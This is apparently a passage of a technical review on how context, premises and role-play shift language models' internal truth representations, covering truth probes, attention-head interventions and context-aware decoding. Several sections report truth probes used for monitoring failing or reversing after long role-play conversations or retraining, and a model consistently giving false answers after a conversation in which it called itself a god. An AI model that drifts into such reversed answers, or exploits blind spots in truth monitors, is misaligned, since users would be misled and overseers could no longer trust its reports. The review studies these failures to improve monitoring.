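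The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a remembered rule about the paradox. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were working out what the speaker believed. They may do worse in everyday conversations, which don't resemble a famous puzzle and where the speaker's sincerity is rarely stated.

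### When a frame ends

Users often move from a story or supposition to the real world without saying so. Suppose a user is writing a novel in which a healer cures a fever with foxglove tea, and asks, "How much should she drink?" The question is probably about a character, but "she" could be the user's sick daughter. The model should mention that foxglove is poisonous even if it is fairly sure that the question is about the novel, because reading the warning takes a few seconds and leaving it out could kill someone.

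If the user instead asks, "Would that really work?", the model should answer no, whether the user is a novelist who wants a realistic plot or a parent with a sick child.

Some frames also apply to questions about the frame itself. If a user has declared "opposite day" and then asks, "Are we still playing?", a model that is still playing has to answer "no". It would also answer "no" if the game were over, so to answer clearly it has to step out of the game and explain that it has been reversing its answers and will continue until the user tells it to stop.

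Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but during a role-play, "Are you human?" may be a line meant for Claude's character. Claude has good reason to answer sincerely if the question doesn't fit the story or the user suddenly seems worried. A fictional frame can also keep affecting a model after it has served its purpose. After a conversation in which an AI calls itself a god, Gemma 3 answered fewer ordinary questions about itself correctly. Such role-play can also change a model's internal activations.

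Even a clear frame doesn't settle whether the model should point out that something inside it is false. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, wants a model to recognise the user's belief first and then check the facts if appropriate. Nguyen and Salim warn that confirming a belief and correcting it can conflict. This can happen in a multiple-choice test if checking the facts leads the model to the wrong option. A normal reply to someone who believes people use only 10% of their brain can do both: "You said you believe it's 10%. That's actually a myth, and people use all of their brain."

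Correcting every falsehood would be annoying and sometimes harmful. A note-taking assistant should record what a witness said without correcting it. A therapist's assistant may need to describe a patient's delusion accurately before anyone decides how to respond to it.

The best test is probably whether the user seems likely to act on the falsehood, and how much harm that could do. If someone asks what the Death card means, the model can explain it without discussing whether tarot works. But if they add that they took the card as a sign to stop taking their insulin, the model should tell them plainly that tarot can't predict their health and that stopping insulin could kill them.

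## How models represent truth internally with and without context

When a model playing Charles Darwin says that an invisible aether carries light, its answer doesn't show whether the model still represents the claim as false internally. Researchers look for such a representation in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on all the text so far, so the same sentence produces different activations after a physics textbook than after a Victorian role-play.

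### Probes and truth directions

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, which define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If true statements tend to fall in one region of this space and false ones in another, a simple classifier, called a probe, can separate them.

One of the simplest is the mass-mean probe. The researcher runs the model on statements already known to be true or false, records the activations x at the end of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

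θ = (mean of x over true statements) − (mean of x over false statements)

The result, θ, is the truth direction. The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction:

p(x) = σ(θ · (x − μ))

where μ is the average over all the training statements and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ is (2, −1) and μ is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (3, 2) gets σ(1.5), or about 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true.

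Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that probes trained to tell true from false on one set of simple statements also worked on others. Pushing a false statement's activations along the truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, made the model more likely to call the statement true. Such directions may arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this process in a one-layer model.

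A probe learns whatever separates its two training sets. That could be truth, but it could also be how familiar a statement sounds or which answer people expect from an assistant. These usually coincide for ordinary facts without context, but they can differ when context is added.

### The effect of a premise

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested how a preceding sentence changes a probe's score. The tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo 7B. These models are now old, so the results are best read as the start of this line of work.

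In a simplified example, the hypothesis h is that New York's days are shortest in December, and the premise is that December falls in New York's winter. The prompt calls the premise either correct (q⁺) or incorrect (q⁻). The premise effect is the change in the hypothesis's score when the prompt affirms the premise:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores express other changes as multiples of this one:

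E1 = |p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 should be zero, because neither random letters nor an unrelated premise bears on the hypothesis. E3 and E4 test two explanations of how a model uses a premise. If it takes the premise as stated, calling a supporting premise incorrect shouldn't make the hypothesis more probable, so E3 should be zero. If it relies on its own estimate of whether December is in winter, the words "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference, so E4 should be zero. The two errors add up to at least 1, so no model can fit both explanations.

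Schouten and colleagues write the own-view hypothesis as the probability that h and the premise are both true, plus the probability that h is true and the premise false. That sum equals the probability of h, so the premise should have no effect. The hypothesis makes more sense if the premise works as a reminder. Mentioning winter, even to deny it, might lead the model to use facts it would not otherwise have used.

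The table gives Llama 2 7B's average scores for hypotheses that follow from their premises. The errors are averages over individual examples and also cover hypotheses that contradict their premises, so they can't be calculated exactly from the scores beside them.

| Material and probe | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, mass-mean probe trained without premises | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
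| School science, mass-mean probe trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Picture descriptions, logistic regression trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

On the science questions, the model mostly took the premise as stated. Affirming the premise raised the score a lot, and denying it brought the score almost back to where it started. The results for picture descriptions were mixed. Calling "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description still made "The children are wet" more probable. The model never saw the picture, so its own view of the premise can't explain this. It may have responded to the words in the premise despite the denial, or inferred that the description was nearly right and that the picture showed three wet children instead of four.

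The large effects of irrelevant premises are more troubling. Random letters moved the scores about half as much as a relevant premise did for the better probes, and about as much for some of the probes trained without premises. Some effect from the unrelated science premises is understandable, because they were distractors that had looked potentially relevant to the question, but that doesn't explain the effect of random letters. Schouten and colleagues conclude that these probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models, though they can't tell how much of the problem comes from the probes and how much from the models.

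They also looked for a layer where the probe classified hypotheses accurately without being affected by the premises, but didn't find one. So these models don't seem to represent truth separately from context. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. This fits the finding by Li, Li and colleagues that post-training strengthened models' preference for documents.

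Schouten and colleagues tested whether the truth direction affects later judgments by shifting the premise's activations while leaving the text unchanged. When they moved affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, hypotheses that followed from the premises scored lower, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that contradicted them scored higher. A premise's position along the truth direction therefore helps determine how the model represents the sentences after it.

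### How context turns and stretches truth vectors

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a separate truth vector for each statement instead of one direction for all of them. They instructed a model to support the statement in one prompt and refute it in another, and recorded the activations just before its reply. Subtracting the activations for the factually wrong position from those for the right one gives the vector v. They did this with a context (c) and with none (n), then compared the two vectors:

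cos α = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)

relative length = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

The angle α is 0° if the context leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 90° if the new direction has no component along the original one. The second formula squares the lengths, so a value of 1.34 means the vector became about 16% longer.

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90° in the early layers. It fell sharply in the middle layers, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In the later layers it either levelled off or rose again. The early angle was probably close to 90° because the two directions were unrelated in those layers. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always about 90° apart. Probes also did poorly in the early layers, so these layers may contain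 little information about truth yet.

Contradictory passages turned the vectors more than supporting ones did. At Llama's last layer, contradictory passages from ConflictQA turned them 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did. Supporting passages turned them 7 to 10 degrees less than random Wikipedia paragraphs or passages about other statements did. In three of the four models, the angle for contradictory passages kept growing in the later layers. Adarsh and colleagues attribute this growth to continued competition between the passage and the model's background knowledge.

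Contradictory passages lengthened the last-layer vectors more than supporting passages did in only one model, SmolLM3 3B, where the relative lengths were 1.26 and 1.16. In Llama, the relative length was 1.20 with contradictory passages and 1.34 with supporting ones, and in the other two models contradictory passages slightly shortened the vectors. The paper's general statement that conflict produces larger geometric changes therefore holds for direction but mostly not for length.

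The contradictory passages were also written to conflict with GPT-4's answers, so some may not have contradicted what these much smaller models had learned. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may lack the relevant knowledge.

Another problem with calling these changes in truth is that swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a statement would reverse both of its vectors without changing their angle or relative length. The angle and relative length measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Separate probes in the same paper did distinguish true from false statements, so the activations contain information about truth, but the angles don't isolate it.

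Adarsh and colleagues suggest that an unusually large angle in the later layers could signal that a retrieved document conflicts with the model's background knowledge. That seems worth testing, but the angle correlated only weakly with changes in the model's output probabilities. A large angle might therefore reveal a conflict without indicating whether the model's answer will follow the document or its background knowledge.

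### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

If context rotates a model's truth direction by 30 degrees, a probe trained without context separates true and false statements less clearly but still scores the true ones higher. If the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the probe scores false statements higher. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals of this kind in Gemma 3 27B.

They used both general questions, like the one about sound in a vacuum, and questions about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.) They trained the probe only on the general questions. They filled in the model's turn after each question, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word so they could score both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have chosen.

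When the user announced "opposite day", the first probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained began to score wrong answers as factual. It had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts. The new probe had to use a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was reversing its answers.

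They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −0.5 and 1.5, it subtracts 2. A negative total means that the probe mostly ranks the wrong answers higher.

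The experimenters then replayed the conversation about consciousness and the one in which an AI ends up describing itself as a god, which starts from the spiritual power of chakras. Gemma had written neither. The margin for general questions stayed positive in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage correct:

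| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | Not tested | 0 |

The consciousness questions are a weak test of factuality, since people disagree about some of the answers. The chakra result is clearer. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so a score of zero means the model consistently reversed its answers rather than answering at random. However, the percentages could come from as few as nine chakra questions, and the study used only a handful of conversations.

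The reversal also appeared when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself, without a prewritten script. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions too poorly at the outset to be given the longer test.

Explicit stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. A requested story about a civilisation inside the sun, placed in Gemma's turn, hardly moved it, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name moved it somewhat more. There were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in several ways, but the contrast suggests that it matters whether the model narrates a claim or makes it itself.

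Two other results suggest role-play. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers restored much, but not all, of the lost margin. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

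The reversal can also affect attempts to control a model. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the model's activations just before it answered, in a direction that made "yes" more likely without an earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made "no" more likely. The effect didn't reverse after the consciousness conversation, so a developer can't assume that an intervention tested in one long conversation will work in another.

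### Role-play that leaves most of the representation in place

A study published five months later seems to point the other way. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical people and five typical figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. Their examples for Darwin in 1882 include these:

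| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood in the top row. If role-play changed only the model's output, their scores should stay about equally low. If the model came to represent the world as Darwin saw it, the aether's score should move towards those of the truths.

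The researchers induced each character with a system prompt, up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or further training. The system prompt alone made Llama identify as the character in every test, so any lack of internal change doesn't mean the role-play failed.

With all the methods, falsehoods the character would accept scored higher than those it would reject. But with prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods still scored much closer to the rejected ones than to true statements. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05.

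Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to such claims. They put the false claim in the model's turn and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, the model had to answer a question that depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
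| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that also trains the model on a description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections on itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more broadly. The falsehoods in that row are about other subjects, and the score rises for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so the row isn't a direct comparison with Darwin's aether. The paper also reports 0.12 elsewhere as a gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods, so that figure may not be directly comparable with the 0.05.

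When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin said he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The model could have been acting out its instructions, which described Darwin as modest. But modesty would apply to true claims as well, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the true claims their era accepted. A model that gives way on the aether but not on natural selection seems to retain some information about which claim is true.

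Some of the supporting evidence is less reliable. The researchers trained their main probe on plain text and then used it on text in chat format. In their own check, this worked well at layer 56 of Llama, but the probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Several of the paper's secondary results come from layer 30, including the finding that prompts and fine-tuning didn't specifically lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected. The main comparison between the two kinds of falsehood also appears at layer 56, so it doesn't depend on layer 30.

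### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups favour a role-play explanation, but they measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues found that the truth direction reversed, while Sturgeon and colleagues found only a small shift from prompts and ordinary fine-tuning.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Source of the role | A long conversation in which the AI makes the claims | A prompt, biographical facts or training |
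| Subject of the claims | Often the AI itself or the conversation's topic | Science, history and other beliefs of the period |
| Where they recorded activations | At "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | At the end of a full statement in the user's turn |
| Training data for the probe | Questions with answers, including opposite day | Plain true and false statements |

The results probably depend on where the activations are measured. At the word "Yes", the activations may contain information about whether the answer fits what the speaker has said so far. The opposite-day control accounts for a rule that reverses every answer, but not for a role that changes only some of them. At the end of a statement in the user's turn, the model hasn't given any answer yet. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn, so the choice of turn alone can't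 explain the disagreement.

The conversations may also have had a stronger effect than the prompts. By the end of the chakra conversation, the AI had made a series of related claims, and denying them would have meant contradicting itself. A model told to be Darwin, however, hadn't yet discussed the aether when the researchers scored the statement about it. Jeripity Venkata's experiments also suggest that a model resists contrary evidence more once it has given its own answer in a conversation.

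A direct test would use one model and one set of claims. Experimenters could replay the chakra conversation to Llama 3.3 70B, then score the same claims both as full statements and as answers to yes-or-no questions, using both types of probe. They could also repeat the test with only a prompt describing the AI from that conversation. If the reversal appeared only at the answer word, it would mostly reflect which answer fits the role. If it also appeared with full statements, but only after the conversation and not after the prompt alone, the conversation would have an effect beyond assigning a role.

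Even a reversal everywhere wouldn't show that the model had stopped representing the claims as false, because another direction might still separate them from true claims. To check, the experimenters could train a probe on several role-plays in which the character's claims are false, with labels that follow the facts, and test it on a new role-play. They could also use the method of Schouten and colleagues to shift the activations of a chakra claim and see whether the model's judgments about related medical claims change. If those judgments changed, the direction would be affecting the model's reasoning about the world as well as its performance of the role.

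### How far truth probes transfer

A probe is most useful if it works on text unlike its training data, and there is some good evidence that it can. Adarsh and colleagues cite 2025 research in which probes trained on factual statements also worked on summaries and on answers based on a supplied passage. In that research, more capable models had more consistent truth directions. Sturgeon tested a probe on the change from plain text to chat format. It ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama and 99% of the time at layer 24 of Qwen3 8B.

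Negation can mislead a truth probe even when a statement has no context. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that models use at least two directions for truth. One points from false to true for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences may mix the two and misjudge sentences with "not". *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes, in models that also have to deal with statements that are neither true nor false.

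Further training can also make an old probe less accurate. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on the altered versions of Llama and compared their directions with the original probe's at layer 56. The direction had turned by about 35 degrees after ordinary fine-tuning, 55 after the training that caused emergent misalignment, and 66 after Open Character Training. They therefore used a new probe for each altered model. A company that monitors a model with a truth probe would need to train a new one after each round of training.

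Retraining doesn't solve the problem of long conversations, where the model's weights stay fixed. Probes trained without labelled examples did even worse there. Lampinen and colleagues tested one such method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance, even on general facts.

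A developer could check for such failures by inserting a few well-known facts into each conversation and seeing whether the probe still scores them correctly. This check would have caught many of the failures of Contrast-Consistent Search, but it would have missed the reversal with the better probe. After the chakra conversation, the better probe still scored general facts correctly but ranked the wrong answers about chakras above the right ones. To catch that reversal, the test questions would have to be about the subject of the conversation, and someone would need to know the answers in advance.

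## How stored knowledge and context compete inside the network

The prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" gives a language model two candidate answers, "London" from the context and "Warsaw" from the weights. To learn how the model chooses, researchers remove parts of the network or alter their outputs and record how the answer changes. Probes and truth directions mostly show what someone can read from a model's activations, whereas removing a part tests whether it affects the answer.

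### From two sources to one answer

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Researchers often describe the feed-forward layer as a store of facts:

FFN(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, kⱼ is the pattern that neuron j responds to, and vⱼ is what that neuron adds. The function σ turns the match between x and kⱼ into a strength, aⱼ. If x indicates that the text is about Poland, some neurons may add information associated with Poland, such as Warsaw.

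The attention heads and feed-forward layers add their outputs to a running total at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

In the Poland prompt, feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the network add stored information at the word "Poland". Later heads carry some of it to the final position, which raises the score of "Warsaw". Other heads copy "London" from the first sentence. Suppose "London" ends up with a logit of 5 and "Warsaw" with 4. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "London" is

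e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 0.73

If removing a head lowered London's logit to 3 and changed nothing else, the probability would fall to 0.27.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, converting the running total into word scores after every layer instead of only the last. The scores of the two capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This method, called the logit lens, doesn't remove any part of the network, so it shows at which layer a preference becomes readable but not which parts cause it.

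### Memory heads and context heads

In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick studied prompts like the one about Poland and found some attention heads that promoted the remembered answer and others that promoted the answer in the context. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues called these memory heads and context heads. Their method, PH3, removes memory heads to favour the context, or context heads to favour memory. If this division held for all prompts, a developer could make a model follow documents just by switching off its memory heads.

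Li and colleagues, who found that influential heads often serve both sources, tested the idea on more than one kind of conflict. They asked a small Gemma model about capitals with no passage, after one false sentence, and after a fluent false paragraph. They removed heads one at a time by setting their output to zero. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false sentence's answer:

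| Head removed | False sentence: context's answer | False sentence: remembered answer | False paragraph: context's answer | False paragraph: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Removing any of these four heads made the context's answer more likely with the false sentence, so all four looked like memory heads. With the false paragraph, however, removing either of the last two made the remembered answer more likely, so they looked like context heads.

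Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they removed larger parts of the network. Removing almost any part made the remembered capital less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely after a false paragraph. This evidence is weaker because the model was already right about 94% of the time without a conflict, so damage could do little except lower the score. After the false paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer was only about 0.03, so it had little room to fall.

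Removing more heads together did not always have a larger effect. After a false paragraph, removing the most effective head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had raised the probability when removed alone. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

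Their two-pass method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid this problem:

1. Using four examples, measure how strengthening or weakening each head changes the probability of the desired answer. Keep a few heads, such as five, that never work against that answer in any type of conflict.
2. Run the prompt through the unaltered model and save those heads' outputs.
3. Run the prompt again, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head.

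If h₁ is a head's output in the first run and h₂ its output in the second, the altered output is

h′ = h₂ + βh₁

A positive β strengthens the head and a negative β weakens it. Changes to earlier heads can still affect h₂, but they can't affect the added part because h₁ comes from an undisturbed run.

The table gives the percentage of true answers from Gemma, averaged over six kinds of fact, when the aim was to favour background knowledge:

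| Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| PH3, using 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Selected heads adjusted in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

After a false paragraph, the unaltered model almost never gave the true answer. Adjusting a few attention heads made it do so almost as often as it had without any paragraph. The stored facts were therefore still present and reachable after the false paragraph, although the unaltered model's output did not show this.

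The method can also make the model rely more on the context. In Llama 3 8B, it raised the average score on five tests from 43% to 67%. Much of the gain came from a test in which the model has to complete a proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than early", where the score rose from 25% to 75%. On questions about passages with swapped names, the score rose only from 19% to 35%.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

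If feed-forward layers store facts, switching some of them off should make a model rely more on its context. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B in *ParamMute*. They compared questions where the model's usual closed-book answer contradicted an accurate passage with questions where the two agreed. In layers 20 to 29, more feed-forward neurons were active when the answer contradicted the passage. But an answer that contradicts an accurate passage is usually wrong, so the extra activity could partly reflect harder questions.

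They then multiplied the strengths aⱼ by zero in the eight layers with the largest differences, which switched those layers' feed-forward parts off. They also trained the altered model to rely on passages. The table gives the average percentage of responses that matched the passage's answer or the closed-book answer across six datasets:

| Version of the model | Passage's answer | Closed-book answer |
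|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Training, with eight random feed-forward layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, with attention switched off instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |
| Training, with the eight selected feed-forward layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |

The selected layers did somewhat better than random ones, but training alone produced almost all of the improvement. Also switching off the selected layers reduced closed-book answers by only 0.8 percentage points and left the share of passage answers essentially unchanged.

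Switching off the layers without training also damaged the model's ability to use the passage. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. With the passage in the context, the perplexity of the correct answer rose from 7.4 to 46.9, meaning the typical probability per token fell from about 14% to 2%.

Switching off the layers made answers that contradicted the passage less likely, but it also made correct answers less likely. This weakens the causal argument, because some of the drop in remembered answers may come from general damage to the model. An experimenter could test for such damage by measuring how much the same change harms tasks that need no stored facts, such as copying a sentence.

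### How reading the passage can weaken recall

In the cases above, stored knowledge and context compete by adding to the scores of different words. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that context can also interfere with recall at an earlier stage. They gave models that accept both text and images a false statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and knew the true answer.

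The table gives the percentage of remembered answers for some of the questions:

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Which country is the building in? | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Who made the artwork? | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Who made the artwork? | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Who made the artwork? | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Who made the artwork? | 13.1 | 6.7 |

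Most of the models relied more on memory when they saw a picture, but the size of the gap varied greatly, and for Gemma 3 27B it was reversed on this question. Questions about birth years showed little or no gap in any of the seven models. The experimenters looked for the cause in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Ministral 3 8B, using the questions with the largest gaps. They measured the model's preference as

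M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(context's answer)

They first removed the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. This moved the preference strongly towards the context for pictures but changed it much less for names, as if the model were already making little use of stored facts there.

Paraselli and colleagues next blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false sentence, leaving all other attention intact. For names, the preference moved sharply towards the remembered answer. When they repeated this but restored the feed-forward outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So attention to the false sentence had its effect largely by changing the later feed-forward layers' outputs. The researchers conclude that this attention suppressed those layers' recall of the stored fact.

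This is better causal evidence than removing a part, because it traces a path from attention through the feed-forward layers to the answer. It still leaves some doubt about what changed along that path, because M would fall whether the feed-forward layers recalled less of the stored fact or started to pass on the answer from the false sentence. Suppressed recall seems more likely, since removing those layers' outputs had little effect when the question named the subject.

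When the subject was a picture, blocking attention to the sentence changed little. The model takes several layers to turn an image into something comparable to a name, and by then the early feed-forward layers have already added their stored facts. To test this explanation, the experimenters copied the image's activations from a late layer into the first one, so the network began with an already recognised subject. The share of remembered answers dropped to near the level for names.

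The models also followed the context more often when the false statement referred to a picture of the subject and the question included the same picture. A different picture of the same subject had a weaker effect. When someone gives a model a corrected fact about something in a photograph, attaching that photograph to the correction may therefore help.

### Context-aware decoding

Changing how a program chooses words can also favour the context, even if we don't know which heads or layers are responsible. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, called context-aware decoding. In one example, a document listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early LLaMA model still answered that Argentina had won twice.

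The method runs the model with and without the document and combines the logits for each possible next word:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

This is the ordinary logit with context, plus α times the change that the context caused. When α is 0, the method does nothing. Suppose the logits in the Argentina example are as follows and α is 0.5:

| Answer | Logit with context | Logit without context | Adjusted score |
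|---|---|---|---|
| Three (context) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Two (remembered) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

If "two" and "three" are the only candidates, "two" has a probability of about 62% with ordinary decoding. The document has raised the score of "three" a lot, but not enough to overtake "two". After the adjustment, "three" leads with about 68%. Its lead in score is −0.5 + 2.5α, so "three" wins for any α above 0.2.

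On questions about passages with swapped names, the method with α set to 1 raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that followed the passage from 10% to 38%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, improved less, from 73% to 77%, and its score on unaltered passages fell from 86% to 83%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions.

JuICE requires access to a model's internal activations, whereas context-aware decoding needs only its logits. Li and colleagues tested both on swapped names in Llama 3 8B and found almost no difference, with scores of 35.3% and 34.7%.

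### When the passage is wrong or irrelevant

Context-aware decoding amplifies whatever change the passage causes in the model's predictions, even if the passage is false or unhelpful. It can even move a model away from an answer that the passage supports. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) gave a model a passage that named Michael Gambon and asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with context-aware decoding it named the first actor, Richard Harris.

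Invented logits show how this can happen. Suppose Gambon scores 5.0 with and without the passage, because the model had already learned the answer. The mention of the first actor's death raises Harris from 2.0 to 4.5. With α at 0.5, Gambon's adjusted score is still 5.0, but Harris's is 5.75. Harris overtakes Gambon because the method amplifies the change the passage makes to each score, and the passage raised only Harris's.

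Tao and Agrawal also tested passages with plausible but misleading details, such as a year close to the right one. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.4% of these questions correctly without a passage, 36.2% with one, and 11.4% with context-aware decoding. Some of these errors are debatable because the prompt told the model to use only the passage. But context-aware decoding also lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 60.4% when the passage restated the correct answer.

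Their alternative decides at each word whether to use the passage. If the probability distributions with and without the passage are similar and the model is confident without it, the method ignores the passage. Otherwise it normally uses the distribution with the passage, and it falls back on a contrastive method for only 1% to 2% of words. It scores 66.0% on the misleading passages in the main results but only 31% in a separate test on 100 such questions, so it is unclear how much it helps there. It also can't distinguish a persuasive falsehood from a useful correction, because either can greatly change the distribution.

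*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models. It didn't include plain context-aware decoding but tested two variants, COIECD and ACD. COIECD tries to detect conflicts between the context and the model's stored knowledge, and to strengthen the context's influence only where it finds them. ACD weights each source by how uncertain the model is with and without the context.

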